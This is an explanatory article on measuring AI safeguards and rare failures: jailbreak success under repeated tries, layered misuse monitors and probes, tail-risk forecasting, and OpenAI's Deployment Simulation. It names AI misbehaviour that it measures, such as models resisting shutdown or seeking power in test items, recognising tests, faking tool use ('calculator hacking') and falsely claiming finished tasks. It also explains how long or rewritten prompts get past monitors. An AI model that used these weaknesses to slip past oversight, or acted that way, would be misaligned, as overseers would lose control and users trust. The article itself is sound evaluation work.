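An attacker who fails can try again. If each try is independent and succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula as for a judge's false alarms. The table sets p to the 4.4% from Anthropic's 2025 test. Its last column assumes that the attacker needs answers to eight questions and makes the stated number of tries at each.

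| Tries per question | Chance of an answer to one question | Chance of answers to all eight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | About 1 in 70 billion |
| 16 | 51% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 89% | 41% |
| 100 | 99% | 91% |

If somebody tries 16 times, a filter that blocks more than 95% of attempts would still let at least one attempt through about half the time. With a miss rate of 1%, an attacker would need 69 tries for an even chance of success.

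Real tries are not independent, so the formula can overstate or understate an attacker's chance of success. The 4.4% is an average over many attacks, some of which may nearly always work while others never do. If 4.4% of the prompts always succeeded and the rest always failed, resending a failed prompt 100 times would not help, and the attacker would have to try a different one. For the eight questions, the formula can greatly understate the risk. It puts the chance of getting all eight answered on the first try at one in 70 billion, but a universal jailbreak works on all eight for the same reason it works on one.

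Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, compared repeated independent attacks with attacks that adapt to feedback. They had a language model attack Google's Gemini, guarded by a monitor, with 100 harmful requests about hacking. The attacker had up to ten turns and received feedback after each one. They ran this procedure 20 times per request, then used each request's first-turn success rate to predict how often ten independent first turns would succeed. By this estimate, the independent tries succeeded more often than the adaptive ones.

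They calculated the prediction separately for each request, which makes a large difference. Suppose that an attack works 40% of the time on half the requests and never on the other half. The average success rate is 20%, and putting that average into the formula gives a success rate of 89% after ten tries. The correct figure is about 50%, because the attack never works on the second half, however many times it is repeated.

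Adaptation may still help attackers despite this result. The attacker's first-turn success rose from 20% to 26% after an automated search improved its instructions. Human experts can also change their whole approach after a failure, as the participants in Anthropic's demonstration probably did.

Repeated attempts also give the defender more chances to detect an attacker. At a 4.4% success rate per independent try, an attacker would be blocked about 22 times on average before the first success, and a company that watches for repeated blocks could ban the account long before then. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) relies partly on this argument. Its threat model assumes that someone developing a biological weapon would have to keep probing the model for weeks or months. The argument is weaker if the attacker spreads the attempts over several accounts or already has a working jailbreak.

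One successful answer may also be far from enough to cause harm. In Anthropic's demonstration, 339 people got past the first question and only four got past the last. In one campaign described in the GPT-5 card, 19 red-teamers with a background in biology spent about 380 hours and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. OpenAI judged that only three contained specific information practically useful for developing a biological weapon. The red-teamers reported a possible jailbreak about every eight hours, but one containing such information only about every 127 hours.

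A stricter definition of a successful attack lowers the measured miss rate, so it needs a good justification. Anthropic's graders count the checklist items in an answer, and the attack succeeds if the answer has at least half as many as an unguarded model's. An answer with 45% as many counts as a failure, even if it includes the one step that the attacker could not have worked out alone. The graders are language models, with the weaknesses of other automated judges. In the public demonstration, Anthropic found that rerunning its grader properly would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of submissions.

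### Two detectors in series

Running a large classifier on every message is expensive, so developers often put a cheaper one in front of it. If the system blocks an item only when both stages flag it, then:

overall recall = recall of stage 1 × recall of stage 2 on the harmful items that stage 1 passes to it

The second stage can reject false alarms but cannot catch anything the first stage missed. In Anthropic's final design, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which refuses only about one in 110 of those exchanges. The probe can therefore raise many false alarms without annoying users, so its operators can set a low threshold to keep misses down.

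OpenAI screens for biological weapons help in two stages. A fast classifier first decides whether a text is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model decides whether it contains dangerous help. The ChatGPT agent card gives the following results.

| Stage | What it has to find | Recall | Precision | Test material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Biology | 96.0% | 73.7% | Prompts and answers resembling production traffic |
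| Reasoning monitor | Dangerous biological help | 83.8% | 64.7% | Difficult cases chosen on purpose |

Multiplying the two recalls gives a combined recall of 80.4%. Out of 1,000 dangerous texts, the first stage would miss 40 and the second would miss 156 of the remaining 960, for a total of 196. A company that audited only the second stage would not find the 40 that the first stage missed.

This product illustrates the formula but does not estimate the real system's recall. The 96% is the share of all biology texts that the first stage recognises, and most of those texts are harmless. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 biology texts are dangerous. The first stage misses 400 texts, which could include all 100 dangerous ones or none of them, so its recall on dangerous texts could be anything from 0% to 100%. Texts that openly discuss pathogens are probably easy to recognise as biology, but disguised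 ones may not be.

The 83.8% figure may be too pessimistic for ordinary misuse, because OpenAI built the monitor's test set from borderline cases and from jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed.

The same monitor did much better on other attacks. Participants on the public platform submitted 277 jailbreak reports, which OpenAI sorted into six groups. Reviewers checked ten examples from each group and found that the monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60. They judged the other two not harmful, so its measured recall was 58 out of 58.

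If those 58 examples were independent, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate would be about 5%. If the examples within each group were so similar that the 58 counted as only six independent examples, the bound would be 39%. Either bound would apply only to attacks like these.

The GPT-5 card repeats the recall figures from the ChatGPT agent card because OpenAI used the same monitors and did not test them again. The figures might not hold for GPT-5. Its training encourages it to give partial, high-level answers where earlier models refused, so the second stage may receive a different mix of borderline texts.

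Whether the two stages make the same mistakes also affects overall recall. Suppose that each stage catches 90% of harmful items when tested alone.

| How the misses overlap | Blocked if both stages must flag | Blocked if either stage is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Both miss the same items | 90% | 90% |
| Misses are independent | 81% | 99% |
| No item is missed by both | 80% | 100% |

Shared blind spots are therefore harmless in a series, where the second stage adds no misses on items the first has already missed, but damaging when either detector can block an item by itself. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and their larger classifier agreed less closely than two text classifiers did, and that averaging the probe's and the larger classifier's scores caught more attacks than using either alone. Their final design uses such an average in the second stage, so it helps only with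 exchanges that the probe escalates.

A dangerous answer reaches the user only if the model writes it and the filters miss it, so either the model's refusal or the filters can prevent harm. The ChatGPT agent gave unsafe answers to 12.1% of difficult prompts from biology experts. If the filters missed 19.6% of those answers, about 2.4% of the prompts would succeed. This calculation assumes that prompts that get past the model are no more likely than others to get past the filters, but a skilled attacker would look for prompts that get past both.

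### How Google weighed the two errors

Kramár and colleagues' Gemini probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They are applied only to what users send, not to the model's answers. The researchers chose thresholds that minimised a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 5 for misses, 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about security, and 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts.

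One percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts therefore counts as much as ten points of misses. Because the weights apply to rates, a single missed attack can still count far more than a single false alarm when attacks are rare. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 is an attack. In 10 million prompts, one point of false alarms is about 100,000 prompts, while ten points of misses is only 100 attacks, so one missed attack counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms. If one prompt in 100 were an attack, a miss would count as much as only about ten false alarms.

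The researchers first gave misses a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 after seeing extremely high miss rates. They published both sets of results. With the lower weight, the probe they selected for further study missed 16.7% of short attacks and raised false alarms on 0.2% of ordinary prompts. With the higher weight, the figures were 8.6% and 0.7%. The 0.7% false alarm rate is 14 times the refusal rate of Anthropic's final design, although the two systems cover different harms and the test prompts are not a sample of production traffic.

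The ranking of detectors also changed. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older general-purpose model that the researchers prompted to act as a classifier, ranked first with the higher weight and eighth with the lower one, even though its answers were the same in both cases.

Kramár and colleagues also tested whether detectors trained on short prompts work on other kinds of input. The long attacks contained a harmful request among large amounts of computer code, and the longest prompts were about a million tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). The table uses the higher weight on misses.

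| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks over several turns missed | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Probe that takes highest scores | 8.4% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 1.9% | 44.0% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
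| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

Averaging explains the worst failure. Suppose a probe gives each of 100 harmful tokens a score of 10 and every harmless token a score of −1, and flags any prompt whose average is above zero. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average is 4.5, so the probe catches the attack. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is about −0.999, so the probe misses it. An attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others, but a large number of harmless tokens can still outweigh the harmful ones.

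Taking the highest score solves that problem, but a longer prompt has more harmless tokens that could score high by accident. The probe that did this caught every long attack but flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts. The selected probe averages scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average, so a single high-scoring token has less influence.

Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, cutting its misses on long attacks to 1.3%, but it made training 22 times as expensive. None of the methods reliably caught deliberate attacks. The selected probe still missed 42% of the prompts that another model had rewritten to avoid detection.

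The weighted average hid some of these failures. With the lower weight on misses, the attention probe ranked third out of 15 detectors even though it missed 92% of the long attacks, because it raised almost no false alarms on ordinary prompts.

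## Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

Google's probes missed attacks that the test contained, but a model can also pass a safety test because no harmful output appeared during it. Suppose that a prompt draws a harmful answer once in 1,000 samples. An evaluator who samples ten answers will see nothing wrong 99% of the time (0.999¹⁰). If 10,000 users then send the same prompt, about ten will get a harmful answer. The evaluation as a whole produces this false negative, because even a perfect judge would have correctly rated all ten test answers safe.

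### Asking the same question again

Language models choose their words partly at random, so one prompt can produce many answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark to five open models, without any jailbreak. They first took one answer per request, generated by always choosing the most likely next word, and then 10,000 random samples per request.

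| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Over that many samples, a judge's rare false alarms add up, as they do with Best-of-N attacks. They could account for some of the increase. But if false alarms were spread evenly across requests, Olmo's 17.9% means the judge wrongly flagged at most about two in 100,000 of Olmo's answers. A similar rate could not explain the 74% for Llama 3.1 8B, though the judge may make more mistakes on Llama's answers.

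Sampling each prompt more times hardly changes the average failure rate, but it reveals more prompts that can fail. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) tested Qwen2.5 7B on 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a benchmark of risks drawn from laws and company policies. The share of unsafe answers was 7.50% with five samples per prompt and 7.54% in a separate run with 150. The number of prompts that produced at least one unsafe answer doubled, from 771 to 1,554. Of the 4,923 prompts that produced no unsafe answers in the five-sample run, 790 (16%) produced at least one in the 150-sample run.

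Five samples per prompt were enough to estimate the average, because they added up to 28,470 answers, but too few to show which prompts were dangerous. Even with 150 samples, a prompt that fails once in 1,000 times has an 86% chance of passing every time.

The two researchers also trained a model to predict which clean prompts were most likely to fail later, using each prompt's wording and the results of the short run. Testing only the top tenth of its ranking found 25.4% of Qwen's hidden failures, compared with 10% for a random tenth. Picking the prompts most similar to known failures worked almost as well. Either method can help an evaluator decide which prompts to test further, but about three-quarters of the hidden failures lay outside the top tenth.

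### Elicitation probabilities and their tail

In the Anthropic-led study *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures among untested queries. They started from a query's elicitation probability, the probability that a randomly sampled answer to it shows a particular behaviour. An ordinary test records only whether one answer was harmful, while the elicitation probability indicates how close a query came to causing harm, even if every sampled answer was safe.

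For their main experiments, the researchers chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a version of Claude without safety training write 100,000 queries about each. Sampling thousands of answers to every query would have taken too much computation. Instead, they wrote one harmful target sentence per substance and calculated the probability that the tested model would produce exactly that sentence, which takes a single pass through the model.

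They then converted each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p, and it spreads out very small probabilities so that a straight line can describe the highest ones. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, the researchers assume that for high scores

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n gives the score that one query in n should exceed:

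Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in large samples. For many distributions, these values follow one of three patterns. In the Gumbel pattern, which Jones and colleagues assume, the share of queries above a given score falls exponentially as the score rises, so the logarithm of that share falls in a straight line.

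Each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −log p by the same factor, where p is the original probability. If that factor is two in a hypothetical test of 1,000 queries, −log p halves with each tenfold increase.

| Share of queries at or above this level | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁸ | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻², or 1% | Forecast |
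| 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻¹, or 10% | Forecast |

The most dangerous query in this test would produce a harmful answer about once in 10,000 tries, so the model would almost certainly pass. Among 100,000 similar queries, however, the most dangerous should produce a harmful answer about once in ten tries.

Jones and colleagues used the fitted line to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a larger set of queries (the worst-query risk) and the share of queries above a chosen threshold. They also forecast the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one harmful answer when each query receives one:

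aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

As with repeated attacks, small chances add up, so the aggregate risk can be high even if no single query is very dangerous.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results from 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. For aggregate risk, they simulated up to 500,000 queries by drawing repeatedly from the same pool. Their method fits a line to the ten highest test scores, while the log-normal baseline fits a bell curve to all the scores.

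The researchers also tested for misaligned actions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. For this test, they varied the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, and forecast how likely the model was to choose the misaligned option under the worst system prompt.

The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast was ten times too high or too low.

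| Forecast | Tail fit | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, dangerous substances | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold, dangerous substances | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, dangerous substances (1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned actions | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts that led to a misaligned action | 1.0 | 4.1 |

The tail fit beat the baseline in every row, but its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. The researchers highlight that 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten, but over all settings 72% were. For the average error to reach 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 on average, or a factor of about 3,000. A developer would not know in advance which forecasts those were. The tail fit was less likely than the baseline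 to give false reassurance, because its forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

The probability of one exact sentence is also a poor measure of harm, since a model can give the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and counted those that contained a key term. Forecasts for up to 10,000 queries had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that no query would be worse than the worst one in the test. When no test query had an elicitation probability above 50% but a query in the larger set did, the forecasts predicted this 75% of the time and missed it the other 25%.

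None of these comparisons extends more than about three orders of magnitude beyond the test. Jones and colleagues think the method could reach deployments with billions of queries, because the line would only have to extend a little further on a logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion is six orders of magnitude, and nobody has checked the line that far out.

### Sampling from a less safe copy

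Estimating an elicitation probability near one in 10,000 by ordinary sampling takes tens of thousands of answers to a single query. To reduce that number, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, in which the evaluator samples from an altered model that produces harmful outputs more often and then corrects the estimate for the alteration.

To build the altered model, the researchers compare the original model's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests. The average difference gives a direction associated with refusal, and partly removing it makes the model refuse less. They can also blend the altered model with the original, or let the original take over after the first few words. An automatic search on a tenth of the requests picks the combination of these settings that should give the most stable estimates.

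For k answers x₁ to xₖ sampled from the altered model, the estimator is

estimated harm probability = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here h is 1 if a judge calls the answer harmful and 0 otherwise, p is the original model's probability of writing that answer, and q is the altered model's.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 samples and the altered model gives one half the time. If each harmful answer is 5,000 times as likely under the altered model, it receives a weight of 1/5,000. In 500 samples from the altered model, there should be about 250 harmful answers with a total weight of 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the original model's correct rate of 0.0001. With 500 samples from the original model, an evaluator would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

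The researchers checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per request. The two sets of results mostly agreed, and importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and made-up facts, and it reduced the number of samples needed most where the behaviour was rarest.

This check covers only fairly common failures, because the researchers left out requests for which ordinary sampling found no harm. Even ten harmful answers in 10,000 leave a 95% interval from 0.05% to 0.18%. Some of their estimates are far lower, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to Phi-4, and no feasible amount of ordinary sampling could confirm them.

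Importance sampling can also miss harm that the altered model rarely produces. Suppose half of the original model's harmful answers are of a type that the altered model writes only once in 100,000 samples. A run of 500 samples would almost always contain none of them, so the estimate would be about half the true value. The estimator is still correct on average, because the rare run that does contain one gives a far higher estimate.

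### The same request in other words

A more efficient way to measure harm probabilities let Angell and colleagues test how much those probabilities depend on a request's wording. They had another model, Grok 3, rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around any safeguards. The rewrites often changed the harm probability by several orders of magnitude. Phi-4's probability of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewrite.

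If users were equally likely to choose each of the 26 wordings of that question, the average harm probability would be at least 0.7%, almost 8,000 times the estimate for the original. Ordinary sampling confirmed the general pattern on a subset of 100 requests. With 100 samples per prompt, Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the originals and 61% of the worst rewrites.

A benchmark with one wording per request can therefore miss most of the risk, even if the evaluator samples each prompt thousands of times. Angell and colleagues suggest measuring many wordings and using the results to forecast the worst of n new queries. If F(τ) is the share of tested queries with a harm probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one new query exceeds τ is

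1 − F(τ)ⁿ

Forecasts from 30% of the rewrites matched the results for the other 70% well. But the researchers split the rewrites at random, so most questions in the second group also appeared, in different words, in the first. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the forecasts would work for questions on new subjects. The formula also gives a probability of zero for any τ above the highest value in the test, so an evaluator would need a fitted tail like that of Jones and colleagues there.

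### Newer ways to reach the tail

Outsiders usually can't alter a company's model or read its internal probabilities. The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) requires only the model's answers. The researchers measured how often models produced extremely long or repetitive output, which wastes computing power but is not harmful content.

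In one run, the researchers estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives an answer of at least 20,000 tokens. They first sent it 1,000 machine-generated prompts, and the longest tenth of the answers had at least 878 tokens. They then varied the prompts behind those answers, keeping only variations whose answers also reached 878 tokens. The longest tenth of this new group had at least 1,719 tokens. The next round raised the threshold to 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the final group reached 20,000. Multiplying these shares, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, gives an estimated probability of about one in 3,000. The run took 3,700 prompts, and ordinary sampling with that many would have produced only about one such answer.

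The method needs a measure with intermediate levels, such as length, which a judge that returns only "harmful" or "harmless" would not provide. The prompts were also strings of tokens chosen by a mathematical procedure, not messages from users. Changing the model that supplied the tokens changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100, and Eshra and colleagues say that their figures do not estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment.

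*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model but continues more copies of the partial answers that look likely to turn harmful. Suppose the model has begun 100 answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and two of them look risky. The method might continue those two in 50 copies, which share their combined weight of 0.02, and cut the other 98 down to 50. Each risky copy then has a weight of 0.0004, so if five of them become harmful, they add 0.002 to the estimated rate of harmful answers.

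Liu and colleagues use the model's internal activations to judge which answers look risky, so their method also requires access to the model. Poor judgments make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. An evaluator who later changes the definition of harm can reuse the same samples, whereas a model altered for the old definition may rarely produce the newly defined harm.

### When the line points the wrong way

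Extending a line fitted to test queries to a deployment assumes that the test includes the kinds of query that cause the worst failures. Suppose one query in 100,000 uses a jailbreak that works half the time. A random test of 1,000 queries has a 1% chance of including such a query, so the fitted line would almost always be based only on other queries. A deployment of 10 million queries would contain about 100 of these jailbreaks and produce about 50 harmful answers.

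In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method of Jones and colleagues on real user prompts labeled toxic in WildChat. They scored each prompt by the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one case, which the researchers picked to illustrate a large error, it was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low, even though it was for a set only about eight times as large as the test set.

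Jones and colleagues had found that their forecasts were more often too high. Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis could explain both results. Chance variation in the top ten scores tends to make the forecast too high, even if the tail is straight. A curved tail can raise or lower the forecast, and a rare kind of query missing from the test lowers it. The queries about dangerous substances all came from one set of instructions, so they were probably more alike than real prompts.

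Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that their worst failures become easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 (a password game) and about 14 (a grid with traps). No one has yet tested the method at the scale of a commercial deployment.

Developers can make test queries more realistic by drawing them from past conversations, but users' habits change. Attackers also search for wordings that work, and Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt.

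### Harm that the judge does not recognise

A forecast covers only the harm that the judge recognises. Broadwater and Broadwater's judge caught 76% of the unsafe answers in a set of 200 that one of the authors had labelled. If it caught the same share everywhere, a true harm probability of one in 10,000 would appear as 0.76 in 10,000. Repeated sampling partly makes up for random misses. If a prompt produces an unsafe answer 1% of the time, the judge would have a 68% chance of catching at least one in 150 samples, compared with 78% for a perfect judge.

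Random misses also have a limited effect on the fitted line. If a judge missed half of all harmful answers in the hypothetical test of 1,000 queries, every measured elicitation probability would halve. Refitting the line would lower the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries from 10% to 7%.

Systematic misses distort the forecast much more. Suppose the judge recognises harmful instructions when they are stated plainly but never when they are hidden in a story. A query that elicits a harmful story 5% of the time would then have a measured elicitation probability of zero. Its score could not be among the ten highest, although its true probability is 500 times that of the worst query in the example. More queries and samples would only make the forecast for plain instructions more precise.

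The published accuracy checks cannot reveal either kind of miss. Angell and colleagues used the same judge for importance sampling and for the 10,000 ordinary samples, and Jones and colleagues looked for the same sentences and key terms in the test and in the larger set. Any harm these methods miss is therefore left out of both the forecast and the result it is compared with.

Importance sampling makes a judge easier to check because the altered model produces many harmful answers. People could label a few hundred of these answers, including some that the judge passed, and apply the importance weights to estimate the judge's miss rate on the original model. They would still find only the types of harm that the altered model produces.

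## OpenAI's Deployment Simulation: predicted and observed rates of misbehaviour

Deployment Simulation is OpenAI's method for estimating how often a new model will misbehave before it is released. OpenAI replays past ChatGPT conversations with the unreleased model, counts the bad replies, and repeats the count on real conversations after release. Unlike the tail forecasts, the method doesn't extrapolate to failures too rare to appear in the sample. For GPT-5.4, the median forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5, but using the previous model's rates as the forecast would have been about as accurate. One language model graded the replies both before and after release, so any harm it fails to recognise is missing from both counts.

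### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps.

1. OpenAI takes a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI does not yet track.
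4. A grader labels every reply for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, OpenAI runs the same grader, with the same instructions, on the new model's real replies.

The grader is GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. It tracks 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven are types of disallowed content, such as hate, extremism and unsafe help with self-harm. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing tool results or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

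The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including about 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively, but froze those for GPT-5.4 before looking at its results.

Tests built from real conversations are also harder for a model to recognise, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. It labelled at least 98.9% as tests in every group of traditional evaluations.

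### A challenge set that stayed at zero

OpenAI already tested new models on Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. The table compares the results of that test with the simulation's forecasts and the rates the grader measured in use. Forecasts and measured rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Category and measure | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
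|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism: unsafe on the challenge set | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Extremism: forecast | – | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Extremism: measured in use | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Hate: unsafe on the challenge set | 11.7% | 15.9% | 2.1% | 5.7% |
| Hate: forecast | – | 20.2 | 27.6 | 25.1 |
| Hate: measured in use | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |

On the challenge set, all four models looked perfectly safe on extremism, which covers praise, propaganda, recruitment and assistance for extremist causes. In use, the measured rate of extremist replies rose more than fivefold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. For a chatbot that gives 10 million responses a day, that would be an increase from 80 such replies a day to 460.

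A challenge set can't show a change in failure rate once every model passes all of it. Suppose it has 100 prompts on extremism and a model fails on such prompts once in 1,000 tries. The model will pass all 100 about 90% of the time. If the next model fails six times as often, it will still pass all 100 about 55% of the time. The prompts may also differ from those that models fail on now, since OpenAI chose them from the failures of earlier models.

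The measured rates are also based on few flagged replies. A rate of 4.6 per 100,000 is about 32 flagged replies in a sample of 700,000, but a rate of 0.8 per 100,000 is only about two in a sample of 200,000. GPT-5's rate of 0.1 per 100,000 would be less than one reply in 200,000, so it presumably comes from a larger sample. The rise from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the true increase could be much smaller or larger than measured.

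For hate, the challenge set correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall at each release, but it was less reliable over longer periods. GPT-5.4 failed on about half as many of the hate prompts as GPT-5, yet its measured rate of hateful output in use was more than three times as high.

The simulation also predicted the direction of change correctly at each release for both categories. For extremism, this is limited evidence of accuracy, because the forecast was 1.3 every time. Williams and colleagues judge direction by comparing the forecast with a simulation of the older model, which gave 0.7, 1.9 and 0.8 at the three releases. If each simulation had about 200,000 replies, a rate of 1.3 corresponds to two flagged replies and a rate of 0.7 or 0.8 to one, after a small statistical adjustment to avoid rates of zero. A single reply may therefore have determined the predicted direction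 at two of the three releases.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Among the disallowed-content rates that can be compared with the challenge set, 13 changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the challenge set 7. Their predictions differed for five changes, and the simulation was correct each time. Three of those five were the extremism results, where the challenge set predicted no change. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was correct eight times and the challenge set nine times, both close to chance.

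Across 60 pairs of forecasts and outcomes, the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91. This mostly shows that the simulation distinguishes common misbehaviour from rare misbehaviour, because the rates range from about one to several hundred per 100,000. The previous model's rates also do this. For GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both, but the largest is a factor of 21 for the forecasts and about five for GPT-5.2's rates.

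The researchers had registered a formal comparison in advance. For each category, they scored a forecast p against K flagged replies out of N:

score = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

A lower score means the outcome was less surprising given the forecast. The simulation scored lower than GPT-5.2's rates in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The one-sided p-value was 0.66, so the test provides no evidence that the simulation predicts better overall than the last release's rates.

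This test hardly reflects the rarest harms. The simulation predicted GPT-5.4's rate of extremism better than GPT-5.2's rate did, but it was worse at predicting the rate of fabricated facts, which was 322 per 100,000 replies. The loss on fabricated facts counted about 70 times as much as the gain on extremism. The simulation had the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. A developer can't use this difference to decide which forecasts to trust, because it doesn't know before release which rates will change.

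The results also depended on which version of the forecasts the researchers tested. The table gives the p-values for tests of whether the simulation beat each alternative.

| Version | Against GPT-5.2's rates | Against the challenge set |
|---|---|---|
| Registered on 6 March 2026, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Amended on 20 April, after release | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after the researchers saw the results | 0.66 | 0.047 |

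In April, the researchers made the simulation more realistic and replaced the forecasts. They say nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. They later found they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which had made that alternative look worse than it was. They also fixed an error in the challenge-set estimates, which made those estimates stronger.

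Williams and colleagues disclose all this and warn against treating the final 0.047 as confirmatory. Only the March forecasts came entirely before release, and they did not significantly beat either alternative. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the 92% and 54% success rates on large changes but omitted the failed comparison with the previous model's rates.

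OpenAI used the method again for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that disallowed mental health responses would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI also reported that it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much.

### Why the calculator forecast failed

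The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the measured rate was 35.2. At 10 million responses a day, these rates correspond to 170 predicted cases and 3,520 actual ones. Using GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 as the forecast would have been much closer.

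To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer again in its own real conversations. The model and the conversations are the same, so any gap between these simulated replies and the actual ones comes from the simulation. They then compared these simulated replies with the ones GPT-5.4 gave in GPT-5.2's conversations, which isolates the effect of using older conversations.

Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. Without them, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main problem was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and say they have since fixed it.

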